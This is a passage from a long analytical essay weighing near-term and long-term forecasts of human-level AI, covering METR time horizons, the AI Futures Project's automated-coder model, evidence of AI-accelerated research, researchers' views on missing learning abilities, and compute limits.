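The two rates give dates less than a year apart for when AI could do tasks that take a person a working month, so the near-term case doesn't depend on the faster rate. A bigger problem is that METR can't currently check any of these dates. It warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. Opus 4.6 was less than half a doubling short of that limit. METR's estimate for the next notable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least" 16 hours, which fits either rate.

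Many people object to the 50 percent bar because few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the success rate follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, those two points imply a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 percent.

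How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. If a test program can recognise a correct answer, a user can let the model try five times. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time, though in practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Few people would want to review five versions of a month-long project, so the 80 percent figure is the better guide for that kind of work. For Opus 4.5, the gap between the 50 and 80 percent figures was 3.4 doublings, or 14 months at one doubling every four months. Requiring higher reliability therefore delays the dates in the table by a year or two, and would refute the forecast only if the gap kept widening.

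Software also suits AI because much of it is text and a computer can check the result. METR applied the same method to other kinds of task in 2025 and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, that is a lag of around two years. Horizons for self-driving were growing much more slowly.

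The slowdown that Ord's argument implies had not appeared in METR's figures by early 2026. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason, that RL will by then make up a sizable share of spending on compute. But it still takes the current rate to suggest AGI in about three years, so accepting Ord's point doesn't require believing that AGI needs a long period of research.

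Stronger evidence against the trend comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff set. The models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes Naam's allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR's chart puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours for the same success rate, and task lengths extrapolated from later models' benchmark scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

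Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to 3.3, which is seven months of progress if task lengths double every four months. Even the full factor of 33 would amount to only 20 months if it stayed constant.

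But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend, or the forecasts built on it, would predict. If that continues, benchmark horizons will reach a working month well before horizons on real projects do. The data cover only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably choose harder ones as the models improve. Still, AI would have to take over these tasks to speed up AI research, so they are more relevant to the near-term case than METR's tasks.

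### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project has turned these trends into the most detailed public forecast. Its main milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though the engineers might still be useful at that point. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) set out the original method, which used METR's horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) an automated coder would need.

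The AI Futures Project now thinks this method has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon, measured at 80 percent success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast for an automated coder about six months earlier.

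Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. Going from Mythos Preview's 4 hours at 80 percent success to a working year takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the same nine would take about two years, and an infinite number would fit into 40 months. METR's data can't yet show which curve is right, though the two diverge widely within a few years.

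For this reason the AI Futures Project added two other anchors in August 2026. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder and extend the curve to that revenue. The Project concedes that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing capacity a company gives to its customers.

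The other new anchor, and the one with the most weight, is coding uplift, or how many times faster a company's software engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. With a present uplift *u*, a required uplift *U* and a doubling time *T*, the wait is:

wait = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

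Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Estimates | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
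| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The required uplift is the hardest of the three to know but makes the least difference, which is an advantage over the time-horizon method. The method is weakest in how it measures present uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks the study underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The higher estimates come largely from asking employees. At Anthropic, their answers went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

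People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI and believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Kokotajlo accepts that the estimates may be too high, but argues that their growth rate is still informative unless the bias has also been growing. That can't be ruled out, because excitement about AI inside AI companies has probably grown over the same months.

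In April 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates became slightly earlier in August. A third author, Brendan Halstead, then gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures because they seemed too confident. News stories that still give Kokotajlo's date as 2034 are repeating a forecast that these updates replaced.

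The team changed its forecast again in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that its timelines "have shrunk dramatically". The team thinks a superhuman AI researcher, a system able to take over AI research, is more likely than not in 2027. Mowshowitz disagrees and puts the chance somewhat below half.

Human-level AI would have to do more than automate coding. The Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It expects AGI to follow an automated coder because automating coding, and then research, would speed up later progress. All its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development or companies paused it, the milestones would come later, but the delay wouldn't show that the model was wrong.

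Kokotajlo is struck that all three anchors give nearly the same date, and takes this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he settled his own estimates for it. The anchors also all assume that recent growth will continue, so they would all be wrong if it didn't.

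### Buying and making the missing data

Even if the trends hold for coding, critics can argue that coding is a special case, because the internet is full of code and machines can test it. They can also argue that models learn inefficiently and will stall wherever data is scarce. Near-term forecasters have two replies, and the more direct one is that developers can supply the data. Developers pay specialists to write problems and grade answers. They also commission practice environments, such as a copy of an accounting program where software checks whether the model has closed the books correctly.

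Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a version of this reply in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He grants that people need far less text than models do, but he doesn't think developers have to build an environment for every skill in the economy. He argues that early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and that GPT-2 did better because OpenAI trained it on a broad sample of the web. He expects RL to follow the same pattern, starting with mathematics and code and generalising as the range of tasks widens. Knowledge specific to one workplace can go into the model's input, where a million tokens hold as much as a person would read in days or weeks.

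Amodei's hunch was that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and he gave it a 90 percent chance within ten.

His analogy has some support, since models trained heavily on mathematics and code have also become better at many other things. It is weaker on the supply of training material. The web already existed, at no cost to OpenAI, and covered nearly every subject that people write about. Someone has to build each practice environment and give it a way to score the result. Scoring is easy for a proof or a program, but hard for a decision about which of two quarrelling employees to move to another team, because the outcome takes months to appear and nobody sees what the alternative would have led to.

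Generated data has the same limit. A model can write a million practice problems, but it learns something new from them only if a reliable check separates its good answers from its bad ones. Lifland's forecast uses the AI Futures model, which assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. According to the AI Futures Project, he guesses that treating data separately would lengthen the timelines a bit, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. If Amodei is wrong about generalisation, the delay could be longer than Lifland guesses.

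### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

The other reply is that AI will find better ways to learn. On this view, if AI becomes good at research before it becomes good at everything else, it doesn't matter whether inefficient learning is an engineering nuisance or a deep scientific problem. Coding and machine-learning experiments have plenty of data and are quick to check, so they are among the first jobs an inefficient learner could master. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects this to produce much faster gains within a year or two. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback. He compares the change he expects with what AI has already done in mathematics.

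Faster coding alone has a limited effect on research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job goes 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast programming would only double the speed. The rest of the work includes choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to finish and interpreting results. Halstead cites preliminary findings from P-Zero Research that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

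The best measurements come from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI, which seemed to count against a feedback loop already under way. On 5 November METR published an outside investigation, for which four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to staff, internal data and unreleased models' scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

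Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace at about 2 times the earlier one, within a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is compatible with what Anthropic had said in September. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic's previous estimates were at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, and that the figure rose to 1.9 once METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

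The September finding no longer counts against the near-term case. An AI-driven speed-up of somewhat less than twofold is already large, and it had been growing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that its own safety policy sets.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question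 METR's independence because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

METR raised further doubts about its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If they were taken literally, an uplift of 12 in the uplift formula would put the automated coder four months away.

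The claim that AI caused the acceleration is also open to dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. That could be true even though training compute did not grow faster, since a company can also hire more people and run more experiments. Naam adds that part of the progress in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with competitors.

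Whether faster research could solve the problem of inefficient learning soon depends less on the size of the speed-up than on whether it keeps growing. A scientific problem that would take 20 years at the old pace would take 10 at a constant double speed, but only about three if research started at double speed and the speed then doubled every year. The near-term position requires something like the second case.

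METR's evidence for that is limited. It found that people still run the research, mostly with AI as an assistant, and that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. It saw no major shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR has no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. METR also measured the speed-up in benchmark scores, which improve when people refine existing methods. A new principle of learning might come from the same process, or it might need a kind of insight that benchmarks don't measure.

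## The case that learning is an unsolved scientific problem

A new employee who has never used the company's accounting software can usually learn it within days and still know it a year later. A model may also handle the software well, but often because its developer built a practice copy and trained the model on it. Those who expect human-level AI to require long research argue that models lack this human ability to learn new skills from little experience and keep them. More training, they say, adds skills one at a time without supplying that ability. On this view, someone still has to discover how to build it, and no one can plan when that will happen.

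Most of the disagreement is about whether training adds skills only one at a time. Amodei expects practice on a wide enough range of tasks to produce a general ability, and if he is right, there may be nothing left to discover. Even if a discovery is needed, nobody can predict when it will come. It might take decades or happen within a year, so the argument supports a long timeline less strongly than people tend to think.

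### Training one skill at a time

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, argued for the one-at-a-time view in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies buy practice environments for skills such as using Excel, which Patel thinks makes little sense if human-level AI is close. He argues that the practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he believes they can't replace workers, because most jobs are full of small tasks that nobody could list beforehand.

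Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her at dinner that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that nobody would find it worthwhile, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, as would the next small task. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's practice to the old expert systems, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Companies now pay the specialists for worked examples instead.

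Companies' purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a company that expected its models to learn on the job by 2029 would still want to sell one that can use Excel in 2026. Patel himself accepts that training a model once on common tools makes sense, since every copy then has the skill.

His point about robots is harder to answer. With very little practice, a person can learn to do useful work with an existing robot by remote control. The motors and cameras are therefore good enough for that work, but the robot lacks a learner as good as its human operator. This shows that the gap is real and economically costly, but not how hard it would be to close.

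### What researchers think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks the problem is generalisation. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. This could explain why a model that does well in contests may fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the original bug when the user complains. Sutskever suspects that companies make the problem worse, without meaning to, by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

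Sutskever argues that people have a better general method of learning than AI models do. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This is a good argument that a better method exists, though it leaves open whether the method is one principle or a large collection of tricks. Sutskever adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

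Sutskever discusses one possible improvement, a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. In the simplest form of RL, a model learns nothing until the whole attempt has a score. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can tell how badly she is doing without having a crash. But Sutskever thinks a value function would only make RL more efficient, and that developers could get the same results more slowly without one. He considers generalisation more fundamental and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss, so outsiders can't assess the most important part of his case.

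Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has since moved towards larger experiments. In July 2026 he said that it had research worth scaling, and a deal with Nvidia should give it about ten times as much computing capacity, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). This is consistent with what he told Patel, that building the best possible system takes far more compute than testing a new idea. He noted that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors. His diagnosis also seems unchanged, since he says SSI studies neglected aspects of how the brain works, as The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation from unnamed experts that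 SSI's first model changes its own parameters while it reads a document, which would be a form of continual learning. Sutskever had not commented.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to learning from text at all. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen when it acts. The model gets no feedback from the world on whether its continuation of a text was right, the way a walker does by falling. Sutton wants agents that have goals, act, and learn from the results for as long as they run.

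Sutton's view surprises people because he also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay that supporters of scaling often cite. The essay argues that general methods which make use of more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. That is a narrower claim than "scale always beats ideas", which is how Sequoia Capital's guest Dan Roberts summed it up. Sutton now thinks language models partly belong with the methods that build in human knowledge, because they depend on human writing, and that systems which learn from their own experience will overtake them. AI companies could answer that their models already learn from trying things, through reinforcement learning, but people build the environments and choose the scores, and the learning normally stops when the company releases the model.

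Yann LeCun thinks current AI systems lack a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. A system with one could plan by trying out actions internally before taking any. His design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, predicts an abstract description of the next scene rather than every pixel, since nobody could predict details such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

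Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. But the initial video training was about 60 times the number of hours that the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, so the design has not yet shown a child's data efficiency.

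LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long answers. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent for 10,000. The formula is right if models can't recover, but that assumption is wrong for current models, which often notice and correct mistakes partway through a long chain of reasoning. LeCun hasn't changed direction, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

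Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, sees several gaps in current AI rather than one main problem. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI agents lacked continual learning, couldn't use a computer well enough and didn't handle images and other inputs well enough. He also thinks models remember too much, and would like to strip out most of the memorised facts and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up. Karpathy considers all of these problems solvable, so in his view fixing them would take years of work but hardly a great discovery. He has become more impressed by agents since then. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80 percent of it to agents, though the post was about programming and not the other gaps he had described.

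Subutai Ahmad proposes the most radical change. He is chief technology officer of Numenta, which studies the brain for ideas about AI. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi compare a transformer with the neocortex, the largest part of the human brain. The neocortex consists of roughly 100,000 small units called cortical columns, which have much the same circuitry whether they handle sight, touch or language. In Numenta's theory, each column receives a small part of the input, such as the signals from one patch of skin. It uses that input to build a model of the world, predict what it will sense next and suggest movements. The columns then settle on an interpretation that fits all their predictions, through something like a vote.

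Ahmad thinks learning in such a system is local and never stops. Training a transformer normally means measuring the error at the output and passing corrections back through the whole network. In the brain, he says, each neuron makes its own predictions and learns from its own inputs. Doug Burger of Microsoft Research illustrates continual learning with an example from a book by Numenta's founder. Someone repairs an uneven step on the basement stairs and nearly falls the next time he goes down. By the third or fourth trip he no longer notices the step, and he hasn't forgotten anything else.

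Ahmad also cites a study of adult mice that found that about 30 percent of the connections in one part of the brain disappeared every four days and new ones replaced them. Most of those connections were weak, and the strong ones tended to stay. He guesses that the brain is constantly recording possible patterns and discarding those that don't recur. If so, it could try out new knowledge on weak connections without disturbing existing knowledge, which is what developers of continual learning want to do.

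A fixed dataset couldn't train a system like this, because the system moves. Once it reaches left where the recorded learner reached right, the rest of the recording no longer shows what it would have felt. Ahmad accepts that his approach would require rethinking training and perhaps hardware. His account of evolution also partly supports the case for scaling. A mouse's columns are very similar to a person's, and he thinks evolution produced more intelligent animals mainly by adding more columns. Scaling may therefore provide much of the remaining progress once someone finds the right unit.

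All of these people except LeCun see learning on the job as central to the problem, or close to it, but they propose very different remedies. Karpathy would keep most of the present method, while Ahmad would replace nearly all of it. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that something is missing than that anyone knows what it is.

### What a theory of learning would contain

Roberts hopes for a theory of neural networks like the one physicists have for gases, as he explains in his interview with Sequoia Capital. Physicists start with a statistical description of moving molecules and derive the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. They can then calculate corrections for real gases, which don't quite obey the law. In a neural network, the parameters correspond to the molecules, and what the model does, such as writing a poem or solving a problem, corresponds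 to pressure and temperature. Roberts began to work out the connection with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin in a book, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*.

In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), Surya Ganguli, who works on physics and neuroscience at Stanford, takes his test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman. By that test, you understand a system if you can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. An engineer who had to simulate every flow of water from scratch wouldn't really understand fluids. Ganguli wants a series of descriptions of neural networks, each simpler and less accurate than the one before, an approach physicists call coarse-graining. Researchers could move between the descriptions to find out which parts of a network matter for which behaviour.

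One result of this kind explains why training works at all. Training lowers a model's error in small steps, like a ball rolling downhill, and it rarely gets stuck in a shallow valley because a point is the bottom of a valley only if the ground rises in every direction. Suppose, to simplify, that each direction is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. With *N* directions, the chance that all of them rise is 1/2^*N*, which is one in four with two directions and about one in 10^30 with a hundred. A large model has billions of directions. In real networks the directions aren't independent, and near the lowest possible error most of them do rise. Nearly all the valleys are found there, and at higher error there is almost always some way down.

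This explains how a model can fit its training data, but not why it needs so much data. On that question, Ganguli cites work from 2026 in which he and three colleagues derived how language models improve with more data. Until recently, researchers had found such scaling laws only by fitting curves to experimental results. He also cites a 2022 paper he wrote with Ben Sorscher and others. They calculated that error could fall much faster than the usual scaling law allows if a learner trained on the right examples, which are hard ones when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. Their experiments on image recognition gave the idea some support. In practice, it is difficult to tell which examples are worth keeping.

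Ganguli suspects that teaching explains part of the human advantage. Adults put lessons in order, children run their own small experiments, and each generation passes on the books it found most useful, whereas language models learn by predicting the next word in random text from the internet. He writes that closing the data gap "may well require many elements" of the human process. If he is right, that will probably take a long series of improvements, and researchers might never find the single principle that Sutskever is looking for.

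It is also unclear whether human-level AI has to wait for a theory of learning. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the maximum efficiency of heat engines in 1824. In between, engineers greatly improved the engines by trial and error. A theory of learning might likewise come after the machines it explains, and mainly help make them cheaper and more reliable.

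### Where "twenty years" comes from

| Person | What is missing | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Reliable generalisation | 5 to 20 years, for a system that learns as well as a person | November 2025 |
| Patel | Learning on the job | A decade or two, for AI that can automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs | December 2025 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning and several other abilities | About a decade, for AGI | October 2025 |
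| LeCun | World models | Perhaps ten years, for human-level AI | October 2024 |
| Sutton | Learning from experience | No date in his interview with Patel | September 2025 |
| Ahmad | Many local models that keep learning | No date, but he calls the gap "bridgeable" | Undated |
| Ganguli | Principles of efficient learning and teaching | No date | 2026 |

Twenty years is the far end of the ranges that Sutskever and Patel gave, and neither man calculated it. Karpathy said his estimate of a decade was an intuition from about fifteen years in the field, during which he had seen many predictions fail. Patel came closest to giving a reason when he compared continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving at the end of 2025. He expected an AI company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, but thought reaching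 the human level might take another five to ten years.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result doesn't support a particular date, because someone who expects a new method in 2028 would give the same answer as someone who expects one in 2060. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which had only just appeared.

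Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave his estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people reassured by the need for a new method. Under his version of Lindy's Law, the chance of an advance as large as the transformer is 36 percent within five years and 69 percent within twenty. That puts roughly a third of the probability before Sutskever's range, a third inside it and a third after it. For an advance as large as deep learning, the figures are 24 and 56 percent. The chance within twenty years would be even if the last comparable advance dated from 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published the work on deep belief networks that helped revive interest in neural networks.

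Alexander's rule also undermines confident claims that AGI is near. It gives a 31 percent chance that even a transformer-sized advance will take more than twenty years. Karpathy's list might suggest that human-level AI needs several advances, which would make the odds worse. If it needs two, and researchers pursue them independently, the chance of having both within twenty years is 48 percent. Neither calculation accounts for the number of people now looking for these advances, or for the help they may get from AI.

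### A slow forecast without a missing principle

Ege Erdil also estimated about twenty years, but for different reasons. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AI to be able to replace a remote worker around 2045, and he didn't think the obstacle was an unsolved problem about learning. He thinks people overestimate progress because they are impressed by the wrong skills. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years to see, move and act in changing surroundings, but have had very little time to adapt to algebra. Everyday skills feel easy only because brains are so well adapted to them, and they may take the most computation to reproduce. On this view, medals in mathematics are weak evidence that a model could run a small office for a month.

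He combined this with a rough count of the abilities AI had gained. Over the previous decade or so, it had gained a few large ones, such as playing difficult games, using language fluently and reasoning. The compute behind the largest models had grown about a billionfold in that time, so each ability had taken roughly a thousandfold increase. AI still lacked several others, including common sense and agency (pursuing a goal over a long period in unfamiliar conditions). But spending could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before the size of the economy limited it.

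A thousandfold increase in compute takes five years if compute quadruples every year, and ten if it doubles. If three abilities are missing and each needs another thousandfold increase, they will take 15 years at the faster rate and 30 at the slower. Forecasts like Erdil's can therefore follow from ordinary scaling, as long as one expects scaling to slow down.

Erdil's argument is weakest in how it counts abilities, because nobody has an agreed list of them and several could improve together. Agency has also advanced much faster since April 2025 than one step per thousandfold increase would suggest, judging by METR's time horizons and the ARC-AGI-3 score. The evidence on everyday skills supports Erdil better, since METR found far shorter time horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for writing software. By 2026, his median for full automation had moved to 2040, a modest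 change given how much models had improved.

### Gaps that have already closed

Critics of scaling have previously named abilities they said language models lacked. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that a phone resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He expected that even a far larger GPT would never learn this from text. Within about a year, language models could answer such questions correctly. Perhaps their training text included enough about tables, moving furniture and earthquakes for them to infer the answer.

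In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel lists three abilities that once seemed sufficient for AGI: general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. Developers have made great progress on all three, and he admits that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, but it couldn't. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised. He expects to say the same in 2030, when he thinks models will be much better at continual learning but still lack something else.

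The same record also supports a shorter timeline. Each gap looked fundamental until developers narrowed it, and they did so without replacing the transformer. Progress on reasoning took a new use of RL, which could be called either a new idea or more scaling. Sutskever himself concedes that this distinction becomes ambiguous once developers find a more productive way to use their compute. If a similar change solves continual learning, historians may disagree about whether it took a new paradigm.

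The most startling case comes from mathematics. Early in 2026, Ganguli said that only humans could yet go far beyond what they had learned, as physicists did between Newton and Einstein. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. These results are hard to explain if Claude has only memorised techniques.

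But Ganguli's essay also explains how an inefficient learner could find such a proof. A model guesses the next step, and a program checks it. If the step is wrong, the model backs up and tries another. It can then train on the proofs it finds, which makes its next guesses better. This takes an enormous number of attempts, which computers can make because checking a step takes little computation. The proof is strong evidence that present methods can discover new things. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn a job where each attempt takes a week and no program can check the result.

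### Notes, copies and automated researchers

Even if models never learn as people do, there may be a substitute. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that in-context learning could become good enough to serve as continual learning. As in Amodei's argument about RL, training in enough varied environments might teach an agent to try things in an unfamiliar situation and keep useful notes. In some respects a model's input already works better than human memory. Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft Research points out that a transformer given a password can process the whole *Odyssey* and then repeat the password correctly, which few people could do.

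Notes work best for knowledge that someone can put into words. The biologist who recognises macrophages probably couldn't write down how she does it. She could give the model a few hundred labelled slides each time it starts work, but whether that is enough depends on how well models learn from examples in their input. The same approach would also have to work for the many other small judgements she makes each week.

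The commenter also suggests considering all the copies of a model together. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies are doing the job and sending back what they learn. Together they gather enough experience to learn it ten times as fast as one person. The company could then identify the skills its copies lack, build environments for practicing those skills and retrain the model. Patel expects something similar once continual learning works, but with diminishing returns, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant will see little that the others haven't.

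Patel also rejects the hope that automated researchers will solve the learning problem. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. The commenter replies that the system would only have to speed up ordinary research, which might shorten the time to a solution from 5–15 years to 1–3 years.

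Patel's objection would also apply to natural selection, which can't learn as a child does but still produced children who can. A search for better learning methods needs many attempts and a reliable way to compare them. Automated researchers could have both if small experiments predict the results of large ones, but the search would go badly if the important differences between methods appeared only after months of work in a real job.

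Pooling experience also requires many similar cases, a limit that more computing power can't remove. The commenter's example is winning a war. A company can put a thousand copies of a model into a thousand accounts departments, but nobody can send them into a thousand different wars, so a general has to learn from the war he is fighting.

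## The argument from the physical limits of computing

Long notes, thousands of copies and automated experiments make up for inefficient learning by using more computing power, so they need a growing supply of chips and electricity. Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that this growth will soon stop producing worthwhile gains. He works at Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods of storing a model's parameters in fewer bits. Naveen Rao, who has sold two AI companies, also expects energy to limit AI, so he has started a third, Unconventional AI, to build a different kind of computer.

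### Why scaling might end by 2027

Dettmers thinks that people who forecast AI ignore the time and energy it takes to move data around a chip. Chips hold data in several caches at different distances from the units that do the arithmetic. The caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of data movement. Dettmers says a designer could easily fit 10 exaflops (10^19 operations a second) of computing power on one chip, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use it.

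When a model answers a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. For each token, the chip must fetch all 70 gigabytes and do about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip can fetch about 3.35 terabytes a second and do up to 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Fetching therefore takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If 300 users share the chip, each fetch serves all of them and the two times are about equal.

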